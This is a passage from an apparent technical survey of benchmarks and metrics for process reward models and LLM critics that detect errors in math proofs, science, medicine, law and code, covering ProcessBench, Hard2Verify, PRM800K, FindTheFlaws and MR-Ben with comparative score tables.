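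Researchers also use different data to choose the threshold. For PRMs with numerical scores, Zheng and colleagues took the threshold that gave the highest F1 on the grade-school problems, one of the four parts of the test itself. This inflates the grade-school score, and the threshold may not suit the olympiad problems. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) also picks one threshold per model by maximising F1, but over all its sources of problems together. *BioPRM* (2026), which checks biological protocols, chooses its thresholds on separate validation data and fixes them before the test.

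Sun and colleagues set a separate threshold for each of their nine fields, using 20 sound and 20 flawed solutions that they left out of the test. With only 20 of each, one solution changes the accuracy on its group by five points, so the choice of threshold is noisy. Tuning by field also requires labelled examples, which someone applying a PRM to a new field may not have. Setting the threshold on mathematics and applying it unchanged to the other fields would be a harder but more realistic test of whether error detection transfers.

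### AUROC

Another option is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. For PRMs, this curve plots the share of correct steps that pass against the share of wrong steps that pass, at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct step scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

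Suppose three correct steps score 0.97, 0.88 and 0.60, and two wrong steps score 0.70 and 0.31. There are six ways to pair a correct step with a wrong one. The correct step scores higher in five of these pairs, so the AUROC is 5 ÷ 6 = 0.83.

AUROC measures only how well a PRM ranks steps. Turning the PRM's scores into verdicts requires a threshold, and a threshold that works in one field may fail in another even if the AUROC is high in both. AUROC also treats steps separately, although a single false alarm is enough to reject a sound solution. It is of little use for a critic that answers only yes or no, because those answers give just one point on the ROC curve.

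### Picking the best of N solutions

Many studies test PRMs indirectly. In a *best-of-N* test, a model writes N solutions to a problem, the PRM picks the one it scores highest, and the researcher checks whether its final answer is right. Because PRMs score each step, this requires a rule for turning step scores into one score for the whole solution. *SCAN* uses the lowest step score, and Lightman and colleagues multiplied all of them. Zhang and colleagues found that the last step's score worked best for PRMs trained on roll-outs, while the product or minimum worked best for those trained on labels from people or a judge model.

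In *weighted voting*, the PRM's scores count as votes for answers. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which *v*(*s*) is the score of solution *s*:

*V*(*y*) = sum of *v*(*s*) over all solutions *s* that end in answer *y*

Weighted voting adds up the scores of the solutions that reach the same answer and selects the answer with the largest total. Suppose there are five solutions to a problem asking for the full price of three jackets. Three give 288 dollars, with scores of 0.95, 0.10 and 0.10, and two give 300 dollars, with scores of 0.80 and 0.70. A majority vote selects 288, and so does best-of-five, because that answer has the highest single score. Weighted voting selects the correct answer, 300, because its scores total 1.50, compared with 1.15 for 288.

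A gain on such tests is weak evidence that a PRM can find errors. Zhang and colleagues had a small mathematics model write eight solutions to each problem. A majority vote was right 66.2% of the time, and at least one of the eight solutions was right 74.7% of the time, so always picking a correct solution when there was one would have gained only 8.5 points over the vote. The table compares four of their checkers on this test and on ProcessBench.

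| Checker | Right answers, best of 8 (%) | F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 69.3 | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 68.9 | 38.9 |
| PRM trained on PRM800K | 64.9 | 56.5 |
| PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data | 64.3 | 28.9 |

The second checker is an *outcome reward model*, which gives a whole solution a single score. It was nearly as good as the best PRM at picking solutions but only half as good at finding errors. The two PRMs at the bottom differ by 0.6 points on one test and 27.6 on the other.

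A flawed solution with a right answer counts as a success in a best-of-N test, so overlooking the flaw doesn't lower a process reward model's (PRM's) score. ProcessBench contains 521 such solutions. Zhang and colleagues found that every PRM they tested, except their own two, caught the error in fewer than half of these solutions on average. Some PRMs also seem to judge a solution mainly by its answer. Four of them gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions.

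With weighted voting, a good result is also partly due to the vote itself. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) describes two PRMs that did worse than a majority vote when they picked solutions on their own, but better when their scores weighted the votes. A poor result is hard to interpret too, because weighted voting can fall short of the best possible choice even when every score is exactly right, as *Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves.

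Large improvements in error detection may also lead to only small gains in best-of-n tests. In *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained two PRMs on machine-checked reasoning. The models' AUROC on ProcessBench rose by about ten points, from 67.4 to 77.3 and from 75.9 to 85.8, but their scores in best-of-seven tests on mathematics rose by only 1.7 and 1.4 points.

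Best-of-N remains common because it needs only an answer key. Sun and colleagues note that researchers outside mathematics have had to rely on it because they lack step labels. *SAPO* (2026) reports both Best-of-N results and step accuracy, which is better practice wherever step labels exist.

### Solving the problem instead of checking the solution

In direct tests, a checker can also take a shortcut by solving the problem itself, or recalling the answer from training, and rejecting any solution that ends differently. ProcessBench has 1,700 solutions with wrong answers, all of them flawed, and 1,700 with right answers, 521 of them flawed. A checker that had every correct answer and compared only final answers would flag 77% of the flawed solutions and accept all the sound ones. If the benchmark scored only detection, this checker would get an F1 of 87. Requiring the checker to identify the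 exact step removes most of this advantage, although knowing that a solution is wrong still makes the error easier to find.

Open-ended problems such as proofs limit the shortcut further, because there is no short answer to compare. A checker could write its own proof, but two valid proofs may differ from the first line onward. Pandit and colleagues count 78.5% of the cases in Hard2Verify as open-ended, compared with 10.3% in ProcessBench. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the best PRM in the table above, has an F1 of only 37.3 on Hard2Verify for finding the first error. It is unclear how much of the drop comes from losing the shortcut, because the problems are also harder, stronger models wrote the solutions, and the annotators rejected steps that lacked enough support.

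### Grading explanations

A program can compare step numbers, but a person or language model has to read two explanations to decide whether they describe the same error. Recchia and colleagues used a Claude model to compare each critic's explanation with an expert's note on the flawed solution. The score is the share of flawed solutions for which the explanation and the note match. It can reveal differences between critics that detection scores miss, as it did for several models in FindTheFlaws.

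There is little evidence on how reliable such grading is. The grader usually gets only one expert's note, so a critic that finds a different but real error may get no credit. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that their grader may favour certain styles of explanation. The grader was a Claude model, as were two of the five models they tested.

They also graded experts the same way. On medical questions, a clinician's explanation matched the note in 34% of cases. The clinicians recognised only 44% of the flawed answers as flawed, so much of the shortfall probably came from missed errors rather than mismatched descriptions. On arguments about code that reached the right verdict for bad reasons, programmers' explanations matched the note in 26% of cases.

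For two other datasets, a model saw the sound and flawed solutions side by side and described the first error. Its description matched the note 93% of the time on university-level theorem questions and 74% on the science questions. A critic that scores 65% on the science questions may therefore be closer to the practical maximum than it appears. These figures don't isolate the grader's mistakes. To measure those, people would have to regrade a sample of the same explanations.

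Explanations can also be tested by whether they help a model correct its answers. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang and colleagues had a panel of models flag errors in 877 solutions to competition problems, and the model that wrote the solutions then tried each problem again. It was right 71.2% of the time when told only which steps were wrong, and 76.2% when also given a description of each error and its severity. This suggests that the descriptions were useful, but not that they were accurate, since a mistaken diagnosis can still hint at a better method.

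## Error corpora in mathematics and proof

Researchers have built a harder corpus of mathematical errors nearly every year since 2022, as models learned to solve the problems in the previous one and find its errors. The early corpora use school and competition problems, most of which have a single final answer. The recent ones consist largely of olympiad proofs, which often have no final answer to check, so an expert has to read every line.

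### PRM800K

PRM800K had a small forerunner in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Uesato and colleagues had annotators mark the first "major mistake" in model-written solutions to grade-school problems. A step counted as a major mistake if it stated something incorrect or had to be undone to reach the right solution. The team then dropped unreliable annotators and ambiguous problems, which removed about 20% of the data and left 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels.

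PRM800K, released by Lightman and colleagues in 2023, has about 80 times as many labels. A model fine-tuned from GPT-4 wrote solutions to competition problems from MATH, and the training data covers about 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers saw the final answer to each problem but no worked solution, because the team did not want to steer them towards one method.

Under the labelling instructions, a step was neutral if it was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, positive if it also made progress towards the solution, and negative otherwise. Read literally, this makes a correct step negative if its calculation is too long to check easily. A PRM trained on these labels therefore learns something about clear presentation as well as correctness. Whoever trains it also has to decide how to treat neutral steps, which Zheng and colleagues counted as correct.

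How the team chose solutions also affected the corpus. In the first phase, which produced about 5% of the labels, labellers judged several candidate next steps at each point in a solution and could write their own if all the candidates were bad. This was slow and repetitive. In the second phase, the team sampled many complete solutions to each problem and showed labellers the "convincing" wrong ones, which the current PRM scored highly despite their wrong final answers. The PRM must have mis-scored at least one step in each, so labelling these solutions would improve it more than labelling obvious errors. This phase ran for ten rounds, and the team retrained the PRM between rounds.

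Lightman and colleagues estimate that this kind of selection makes labels about 2.6 times as efficient as random sampling, but they measured this on small models, using a large PRM in place of human labellers. The selection also meant that only 13.2% of the second-phase solutions end in the right answer, so PRM800K has comparatively few solutions that could show faulty reasoning behind a right answer.

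To join the second phase, labellers had to agree with the researchers' own labels on at least 75% of 30 test questions. The researchers mixed further test questions into the work and removed labellers whose quality fell too low. The 75% threshold is consistent with Zeng and colleagues' estimate that about 80% of the labels are accurate, although agreement on test questions is not the same as accuracy across the corpus.

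How much such noise matters depends on the kind of PRM. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that when PRM800K labels were flipped at random before training, PRMs that output a score directly were highly sensitive to the noise, while PRMs that write out their reasoning first were robust. Real labelling mistakes probably cluster on difficult steps, so random flips only roughly imitate them.

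PRM800K is of little use as a test of error finding. Zheng and colleagues count only 90 complete solutions in its test portion. The rest stop at the first error, which reveals its location. PRM800K is more useful as training data. The PRM that Zheng's team trained on it scored 56.5 on ProcessBench, while the best of the other open PRMs they tested scored 42.1.

### ProcessBench

Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench purely as a test set. Its four tiers consist of 400 solutions to grade-school problems from GSM8K and 1,000 solutions to problems from each of MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, wrote the solutions.

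One MATH problem asks for the whole number *n* between 0 and 180 for which cos *n*° = cos 568°. The solution correctly subtracts 360° to get cos 208°. It then uses the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which lacks a minus sign and leads towards 28 instead of the correct answer, 152. The label marks this step as the error. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model, found the error by testing the identity at 30°.

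The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and had to pass an examination first. Even so, they hesitated over olympiad problems they were unsure how to solve, so Zheng's team gave them reference solutions. Three annotators labelled each solution. If they disagreed, the team added a fourth and then a fifth until three people gave the same label, and discarded the solution if no three of the five agreed.

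This removed about 30% of the solutions. Among the remaining flawed Omni-MATH solutions, the first three annotators had agreed immediately on only 47.8%, compared with 95.9% of the sound grade-school solutions. The discarded cases were therefore probably the hardest to judge, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, and scores on the remaining ones are likely to overstate checkers' ability. Some of the discarded solutions might still have been usable for testing error detection, since annotators who name different steps still agree that the solution is flawed.

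The table gives F1 scores from the original tests. Skywork-PRM-7B is a PRM, and the others are language models prompted as critics.

| Checker | Grade school | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.9 | 5.1 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 5.1 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
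| o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

Every checker did worse on olympiad problems than on school problems, but the size of the drop varied widely. The PRM was within nine points of GPT-4o on grade-school problems but more than 30 points behind on Omni-MATH. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons at length before answering, scored only 11 points lower on the hardest tier than on the easiest.

The average of 87.9 in 2024 left only 12 points to gain, and label errors probably put some of those out of reach, so ProcessBench can do little to separate the strongest models of 2026. Its solutions are also short, which is why Wang and colleagues left it out of their 2026 tests. It can still rank PRMs and small open models, and researchers were using it in 2026 to test PRMs trained without step labels.

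### Hard2Verify

Pandit and colleagues made Hard2Verify from 80 problems set in ten olympiads and similar contests, focusing on those from 2024 or later. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, among the strongest models of 2025, each wrote one solution to every problem. The team removed solutions with unsuitable formatting or garbled output, which left 200.

Annotators, most of them with advanced degrees, labelled 1,860 steps with the official solutions at hand and marked 780 as wrong. The labels went through three rounds of review. The work took over 500 hours, or about two and a half hours per solution. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only four of its 72 solutions had no wrong steps.

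The standard was that of a strict contest jury. A true statement failed if the solution did not support it well enough. A step also failed if it depended on an earlier mistake, so steps 4, 5 and 6 of the jacket solution would all fail, even though the multiplication in step 4 is correct.

Checkers that had looked competent on ProcessBench did badly here. These are their F1 scores for finding the first error:

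| Checker | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.2 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.0 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.2 | 18.9 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 8.4 |

The three general language models had an advantage on ProcessBench, where their verdicts came from a majority vote over eight attempts, but that is unlikely to explain drops of this size. When Pandit and colleagues ordered the critics from strongest to weakest, the share of correct steps accepted rose slowly towards 100% and the share of wrong steps caught fell quickly towards zero, so the weakest critics accepted nearly every step.

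For example, in a solution to a shortlisted problem for the 2023 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), Gemini 2.5 Pro needed two polynomials to be identical but showed only that they were equal at a single point. A human annotator rejected the step for that reason, but Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, accepted it without mentioning the gap. Steps like this contain no wrong calculation, so a checker has to ask whether the evidence is enough to support the claim.

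GPT-5 scored 69.7 for finding the first error, the best of the 29 checkers, and part of the shortfall came from how the question was asked. When the prompt asked models to judge every step, and the first step they rejected was taken as the answer, GPT-5 rose to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 52.5 to 62.8. Seed-OSS-36B fell from 45.2 to 33.6 with the same change, so no single prompt is fair to all models.

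Longer reasoning also helped. On the task of judging every step, gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting and 74.6 at its highest. For the smaller gpt-oss-20B, a majority vote over up to 16 quick attempts brought almost no gain.

Newer models have not clearly improved on these results. GPT-5 had scored 85.8 on the task of judging every step. When Wang and colleagues repeated the task with the same prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 85.3. When they used a more elaborate prompt of their own, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69.5. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 83.1 in the original test.

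The prompt is a more likely explanation for Gemini's result than such a large decline in its ability to check mathematics. Wang and colleagues asked for a list of specific defects and counted every unlisted step as correct. Hard2Verify also labels later steps that depend on an error as wrong, so a critic that reports only the original error is marked as missing the rest. The results for Opus 4.6 fit this explanation, since 81.7% of the steps it flagged were wrong but it flagged only 62.5% of the wrong steps. Pooling findings from several models mostly recovered missed errors. A panel of three copies of gpt-oss-120B beat Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by up to 12 points, at 8 to 16% of the cost of Opus.

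Hard2Verify can therefore still measure progress in locating the first error, but its 200 solutions are too few to reliably rank models that are a few points apart.

### Corpora of graded proofs

Giving each proof a single grade takes much less work than labelling its steps, so corpora of graded proofs can be larger, but they contain less information about where the errors are.

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs of 1,010 problems, about 84% of them at high-school level and the rest from undergraduate contests. Thirteen judges, who had all taken part in the IMO or reached the final stage of selection for it, graded the proofs in four weeks. They marked each proof as correct or incorrect, wrote a short justification, and could attach comments to particular sentences. They judged 43% of the proofs correct.

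After several hundred proofs had been graded, Dekoninck and colleagues began to show judges a list of possible problems written by o4-mini. This could have biased the judges' grades towards the model's opinion, so they compared how often judges agreed with o4-mini before and after the change. They found no significant difference.

Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs independently and agreed on 90.4% of them. If each judge errs with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, then

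0.904 = (1 − *p*)² + *p*²

because two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. This gives *p* of about 5%. The true rate is probably higher. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, and an error that one expert overlooks is more likely than average to escape another.

The corpus also shows that models rarely tell a checker when they have failed to find a proof. In more than 1,700 incorrect proofs, they admitted only 114 times that they could not solve the problem, and o3 made all but five of these admissions. On problems with a final answer, accuracy fell by 8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and by almost 30% for o3 when the judges also required a valid proof.

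Dekoninck and colleagues then tested models as judges on 292 of the proofs. GPT-5 matched the human verdict on 89.3% of them, and on 90.8% when it took a majority vote over five attempts, which is about how often two people agreed. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched it on 85.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 on 70.6% and GPT-4.1 on 61.4%. Rejecting every proof would have scored about 64%, because only 36% were correct. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on the corpus raised its score from 70.7% to 83.8%, though the training and test proofs came from the same kinds of contest.

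IMO-GradingBench contains 1,000 attempted proofs of 30 olympiad-style problems, each with an expert's mark on the IMO scale from 0 to 7. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) counted a mark of 6 or 7 as a pass and gave each model a correct solution to compare with the attempt. On a sample of 200 proofs, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the human pass or fail grade on 85.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 84.0%. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 85.1% over four runs, at about a hundredth of the cost of Opus.

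On the full set, Grayzel got the best agreement with the human graders, 87.9%, by passing a proof only when three cheap models all passed it. The graders had failed about one in seven of the proofs that this rule passed. Failing every proof would have given 65.9% agreement. Models of very different strength got similar results, so the remaining disagreements may be due partly to debatable marks near the pass line, but the agreement figures alone cannot show whether this is so.

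Access to the correct solution may explain why cheap models kept up. Grayzel points to *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, where models worked without one and the cheap models were about 10% less accurate than the best. Dekoninck and colleagues found smaller effects when they added a correct solution. Accuracy changed by between −2.7 and +4.7 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant, though the largest gain went to one of the weakest models and GPT-5 gained nothing.

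*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which introduced IMO-GradingBench, reports an apparently much stronger result for a grader called ProofAutoGrader. Its average grades for 14 models, across 840 solutions, correlated with human averages at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. Averaging cancels many mistakes on single proofs, so a grader can be good enough to rank models but too unreliable to judge whether a particular proof is right. The paper recommends using the grader alongside human checking when the grade of an individual proof matters.

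Models find it harder to assign partial credit than to mark a proof as pass or fail, because they have to judge how serious an error is as well as find it. In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) graded 90 proofs written by Gemini 2.5 Pro on a four-point scale and annotated the errors in detail. Models' grades matched the human grades better when the models first analysed reference solutions and wrote a marking scheme for the problem.

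In October 2026, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues published *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, which describes a test with injected errors. They took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and added mistakes that would lose a chosen number of marks, such as using a lemma without justifying it, to produce 48 solutions with known flaws. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The penalty grows with the square of the gap between two marks, so a three-point gap counts nine times as much as a one-point gap.

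Two experts reached 0.76, giving exactly the same mark in 58% of cases and marks within one point of each other in 85%. No model reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and the marking scheme. Without these, the best score was 0.53. In a closer comparison of four models, Kimi-K2.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-27B gave on average between 1.4 and 2.2 marks too many out of seven, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was slightly too harsh. Pandit and colleagues saw the same leniency towards flawed proofs in weak checkers.

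The score of 0.53 probably understates how well models find errors. Ospanov and colleagues compared the models' marks with marks based on a scheme that the models could not see, so a model could find a mistake and still guess wrongly how many points to deduct. The set is also small, and its errors are injected. Still, the result shows that a model that does well at pass-or-fail grading is not necessarily good at judging how serious an error is, which a reader of a flawed proof often needs to know.

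### What machine-checked proof changes

The checking program for a formal language such as Lean locates invalid steps in a proof without expert annotators or a critic.

The difficulty is getting the proof into Lean. In 2025, Dekoninck and colleagues compared prose and formal proofs on PutnamBench, a collection of North American undergraduate contest problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote valid prose proofs for almost 83% of the 114 problems they used. The best openly available formal prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, solved less than 19% of the benchmark. A private system, Seed-Prover, had already reached 50% with a more elaborate method, so the gap was narrowing. Grayzel expects people and models to keep grading most proofs in prose until formal methods cover the breadth of research mathematics.

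Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person or model still has to judge whether that statement means the same as the original problem. For example, someone could translate the jacket problem by defining the full price as the sale price plus 20 percent of the sale price. Lean would then accept a proof that three jackets cost 288 dollars, because the mistake about the discount is in the definition and not in a step of the proof.

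Translating a prose proof into Lean is also an imperfect way to find its errors. A model may repair a gap as it translates, and the finished proof then shows that the theorem is true but not that the original argument was flawed. If the translation fails, the prose may be wrong, or the model may not have been good enough at translating. People and critic models still have to judge the written argument itself.

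## Error corpora in science, medicine, law and code

Doctors and lawyers often can't settle a disagreement by working through the reasoning, as mathematicians usually can with a line in a proof. Error corpora in medicine and law therefore depend more heavily on who does the labelling. Recchia and colleagues faced this problem when they built FindTheFlaws, a group of five datasets that covers medicine, science, code, law and Lojban, a constructed language. Modulo Research, where Recchia works, says that most of the flaws were meant to be hard to detect, but that their difficulty varies substantially between datasets and items.

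### How the flaws in FindTheFlaws arose

The medical dataset, Adversarial MedQA, contains natural errors. It pairs each of 319 five-option exam questions with a long answer from an early 2024 version of GPT-4. Recchia and colleagues chose the questions so that GPT-4 got 80% wrong, the same rate as blind guessing, and left out any question whose answer appeared on the first page of a Google search.

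Two clinicians reviewed each answer without seeing the official key, and reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question. Their own answers matched the key slightly more than half the time. On 97 questions, neither clinician chose the official answer. Some of these questions may be hard, some of the official answers may be wrong, and some may reflect American practice, while most of the clinicians had trained in Britain. The team set these questions aside, which left 222.

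From question 150 onwards, the team told the clinicians that GPT-4 got only 20% of such questions right. One clinician, who reviewed the whole set, then agreed with GPT-4 less often (57.6%, down from 69.1%) and with the answer key more often (57.6%, up from 45.6%). The doctors who gave the second opinions showed no such change. Some reviewers' expectations may therefore affect their labels.

The science dataset, GPQA Diamond Plus, has injected errors. It builds on 198 very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. GPT-4 drafted a deceptive solution to each question, arguing for a wrong option. Twenty experts, seventeen of them with doctorates, then tried to make the errors subtler. Their instructions were to fool a non-expert who had time to search the internet and use a calculator, but to leave one clear first error that other experts would agree on. They changed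 165 drafts and accepted the other 33. In 19 cases the team altered the answer options, most often because an expert could not build a good deception around the existing ones. The team set aside seven disputed questions, leaving 191, each with one sound and one flawed solution.

Modified TheoremQA applies a similar method to university-level problems in mathematics, physics, engineering, computer science and finance. Experts had already written correct solutions, and GPT-4 inserted one error into each. The team checked and revised the results by hand and kept 95 questions. In four of these, the corrupted solution still reaches the right answer by coincidence.

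Python650 contains 648 competition problems, each with a program that either works or has a subtle bug. GPT-4 inserted the bugs, and the team confirmed them with test cases and kept only those that GPT-4 then failed to notice. GPT-4 also wrote two reviews of each program, one arguing that it works and the other that it doesn't. Two programmers judged each program, backed their verdict with test cases, and then marked what was wrong in both reviews.

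The programmers agreed about the program in 96.6% of cases, whereas the two clinicians had agreed in only 60.8%. Being able to run the program presumably helped. The reviews were harder to judge, and the programmers reported problems in 323 of the 648 reviews that reached the right verdict.

The last dataset, CELS, has a label on every sentence. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each argued for both answers to 113 two-choice questions, so half of the 452 arguments defend the wrong answer. Nobody told the models which errors to make, but a model defending a wrong answer is almost certain to make some. Ten of the questions concern American contract and evidence law, 55 concern surgery and 48 concern Lojban, whose grammar a computer program can check. Each Lojban question offers a grammatical sentence and the same sentence with its words scrambled.

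Experts marked any sentence that was illogical, untrue, true but misleading, or seriously wrong in some other way. A sentence counts as flawed if at least two experts objected to it, and as ambiguous if only one did. Six practising lawyers reviewed the legal arguments, three for each branch of law. The main reviewer for Lojban was a former chair of the committee that defines the language.

Chance-corrected agreement was 0.66 for Lojban, 0.58 for surgery and 0.52 for law, compared with 0.93 for whether a program worked. About a fifth of the legal and surgical sentences and 16% of the Lojban sentences were ambiguous. Recchia and colleagues excluded these from the scores, much as Zheng and colleagues discarded disputed solutions from ProcessBench.

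### Results on FindTheFlaws

The table shows the best score by any of eight models from 2024 and 2025, next to a baseline. Detection is the F1 of precision and recall, which differs from the F1 used for ProcessBench. Explanation is the share of flawed solutions, reviews or sentences for which the model identified the same error as the expert.

| Dataset | Detection: best model | Detection: baseline | Explanation: best model | Explanation: baseline |
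|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | 0.937 | 0.548 | 0.804 | 0.344 |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 0.799 | – | 0.691 | 0.785 |
| Modified TheoremQA | 0.872 | – | 0.874 | 0.905 |
| Python650, programs | 0.981 | 0.984 | – | – |
| Python650, reviews | 0.970 | 0.890 | 0.768 | 0.596 |
| Python650, right verdict by faulty reasoning | – | – | 0.401 | 0.264 |
| Law | 0.901 | 0.907 | 0.819 | 0.587 |
| Lojban | 0.903 | 0.921 | 0.866 | 0.867 |
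| Surgery | 0.936 | 0.940 | 0.819 | 0.846 |

Most baselines come from one human expert, but the surgery baseline is the majority vote of three clinicians. The GPQA and TheoremQA baselines come from OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which was given the sound solution alongside the flawed one.

The largest gap between model and expert is in medicine. The model's detection score of 0.937 corresponds to about eight wrong verdicts on the 222 answers, compared with about 94 for the clinicians who provided the baseline. Rejecting every answer would have produced 62 wrong verdicts, fewer than the clinicians gave. The clinicians each worked alone, and Recchia and colleagues point out that several together might have done better.

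o3 may also have seen the answers in training, because the MedQA questions have been public since 2021. And each question comes with only one answer from GPT-4, so the flawed answers belong to questions that were hard for GPT-4 and the sound answers to easier ones. A checker could use that difference in difficulty to spot flawed answers without following the reasoning. The result is good evidence that o3 had more information about these exam questions than a single clinician did, but weaker evidence that it was better at following a medical argument.

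GPQA Diamond Plus prevents that second shortcut by including both a sound and a flawed solution for every question. Models score lower on it and make different kinds of mistakes. In tests from March 2025, the smaller reasoning model o3-mini caught 96% of the flawed science solutions but accepted only 56% of the sound ones. On the medical answers, it accepted every sound one and caught 78% of the flawed ones. With nearly the same prompts, o3-mini was in effect stricter in science than in medicine.

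GPT-4o's results show that a model can score about as well as others at detecting errors but explain them much less often. In the March tests on GPQA, its F1 score for detection was 0.69, compared with about 0.70 for both o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But it explained the error in only 41% of flawed solutions, compared with 62% for o3-mini and 65% for Claude. Part of this gap arose because GPT-4o caught only 75% of the flawed solutions. Its F1 score was still similar because it accepted more of the sound ones. Even among the flawed solutions it caught, it explained the error in only about 55%, compared with 65% for o3-mini and 71% for Claude.

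The lowest score in the table, 0.401, is for code reviews that reach the right verdict by faulty reasoning. Recchia and colleagues looked at common failures and found that both models and programmers often missed subtle errors in such reviews. This fits the physics results of Yeadon and colleagues, but the score is hard to interpret because, for most of these reviews, only one of the two programmers had found any fault. That programmer's comments were used as the reference. The other programmer, who had usually reported nothing, provided the baseline of 0.264. The baseline was therefore bound to be low, and a model had to match an objection that a second expert had not raised.

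The ranking of the models also changed with the field. In March 2025, o3-mini gave the best explanations of the five models tested on medicine (66%) and Lojban (72%), but in law it scored 46% while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 82%. The legal part has only ten questions, and the 95% interval for o3-mini runs from 27% to 65%. The Claude model that graded the explanations may also have widened the gap by favouring its own family's style, though Claude did not come first in medicine or Lojban. In the later tests, o3-mini and Claude Opus 4 ranked in opposite order on code and science.

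In March 2025, Recchia and colleagues described Lojban as the only FindTheFlaws dataset on which every model was significantly worse than an expert. By the final version of the paper, o3, released that April, had matched the expert's explanations. The tested models have the most room to improve on GPQA and on the faulty reviews with right verdicts, but the strongest models of late 2026 are more than a year newer than any in the table and may already have made much of that improvement.

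### Seven subjects under one scheme

Each part of FindTheFlaws has its own design, so different results in two fields may come from differences between the datasets. *MR-Ben* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024; not the VersaPRM team) reduces this problem by using almost the same procedure in seven subjects. Its 5,975 solutions cover mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology, medicine, logic and coding. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2 and Mistral Medium wrote the solutions, and all the errors are natural.

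Annotators, who had at least a bachelor's degree, marked whether each solution was sound. If it was not, they also identified the first error, explained why it was wrong and corrected it. Two annotators labelled each solution, and a quality controller settled their disagreements. Other annotators then reviewed the labels, and senior controllers checked a random tenth of the problems.

The team combined detection, location and explanation into one number, the MR-Score:

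MR-Score = *w*₁ × max(0, MCC) + *w*₂ × *L* + *w*₃ × *E*

MCC is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely the checker's verdicts match the true ones. It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for guessing. *L* is the share of flawed solutions in which the checker names the right first error, and *E* is the share in which it also gives the right reason. GPT-4 judged the reasons and agreed with the researchers on 92% of a sample. Zeng and colleagues chose the three weights to spread out the models' scores as much as possible, so a large gap between two models is partly due to the weighting.

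These are the scores, out of 100, of four models that had no worked example in the prompt:

| Subject | o1-preview | o1-mini | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 69.8 | 68.5 | 42.6 | 14.9 |
| Coding | 65.1 | 55.1 | 56.5 | 29.8 |
| Physics | 62.2 | 56.0 | 45.5 | 17.4 |
| Chemistry | 60.6 | 55.2 | 48.2 | 19.5 |
| Medicine | 54.3 | 45.9 | 47.9 | 16.3 |
| Biology | 54.1 | 45.8 | 48.3 | 20.4 |
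| Logic | 46.1 | 30.7 | 31.9 | 16.3 |
| Average | 58.9 | 51.0 | 45.8 | 19.2 |

OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-mini beat GPT-4o by 26 points in mathematics but scored slightly lower in medicine, biology, logic and coding. Gaps in o1-mini's knowledge could explain the results in medicine and biology, but are less likely to explain the result in logic, where the questions test reasoning about a passage of text. The logic problems are also the longest of the seven subjects, averaging about 155 words.

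In a further test, the models received 100 flawed solutions from each subject and were told that each contained an error. Llama 3 70B then found the first error in 34.6% of cases, up from 14.5%, while GPT-4 Turbo barely improved, from 40.9% to 41.6%. Llama had evidently been accepting many solutions whose errors it could locate once told they existed. GPT-4 Turbo mostly had trouble locating the error.

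### Long reasoning traces and agents

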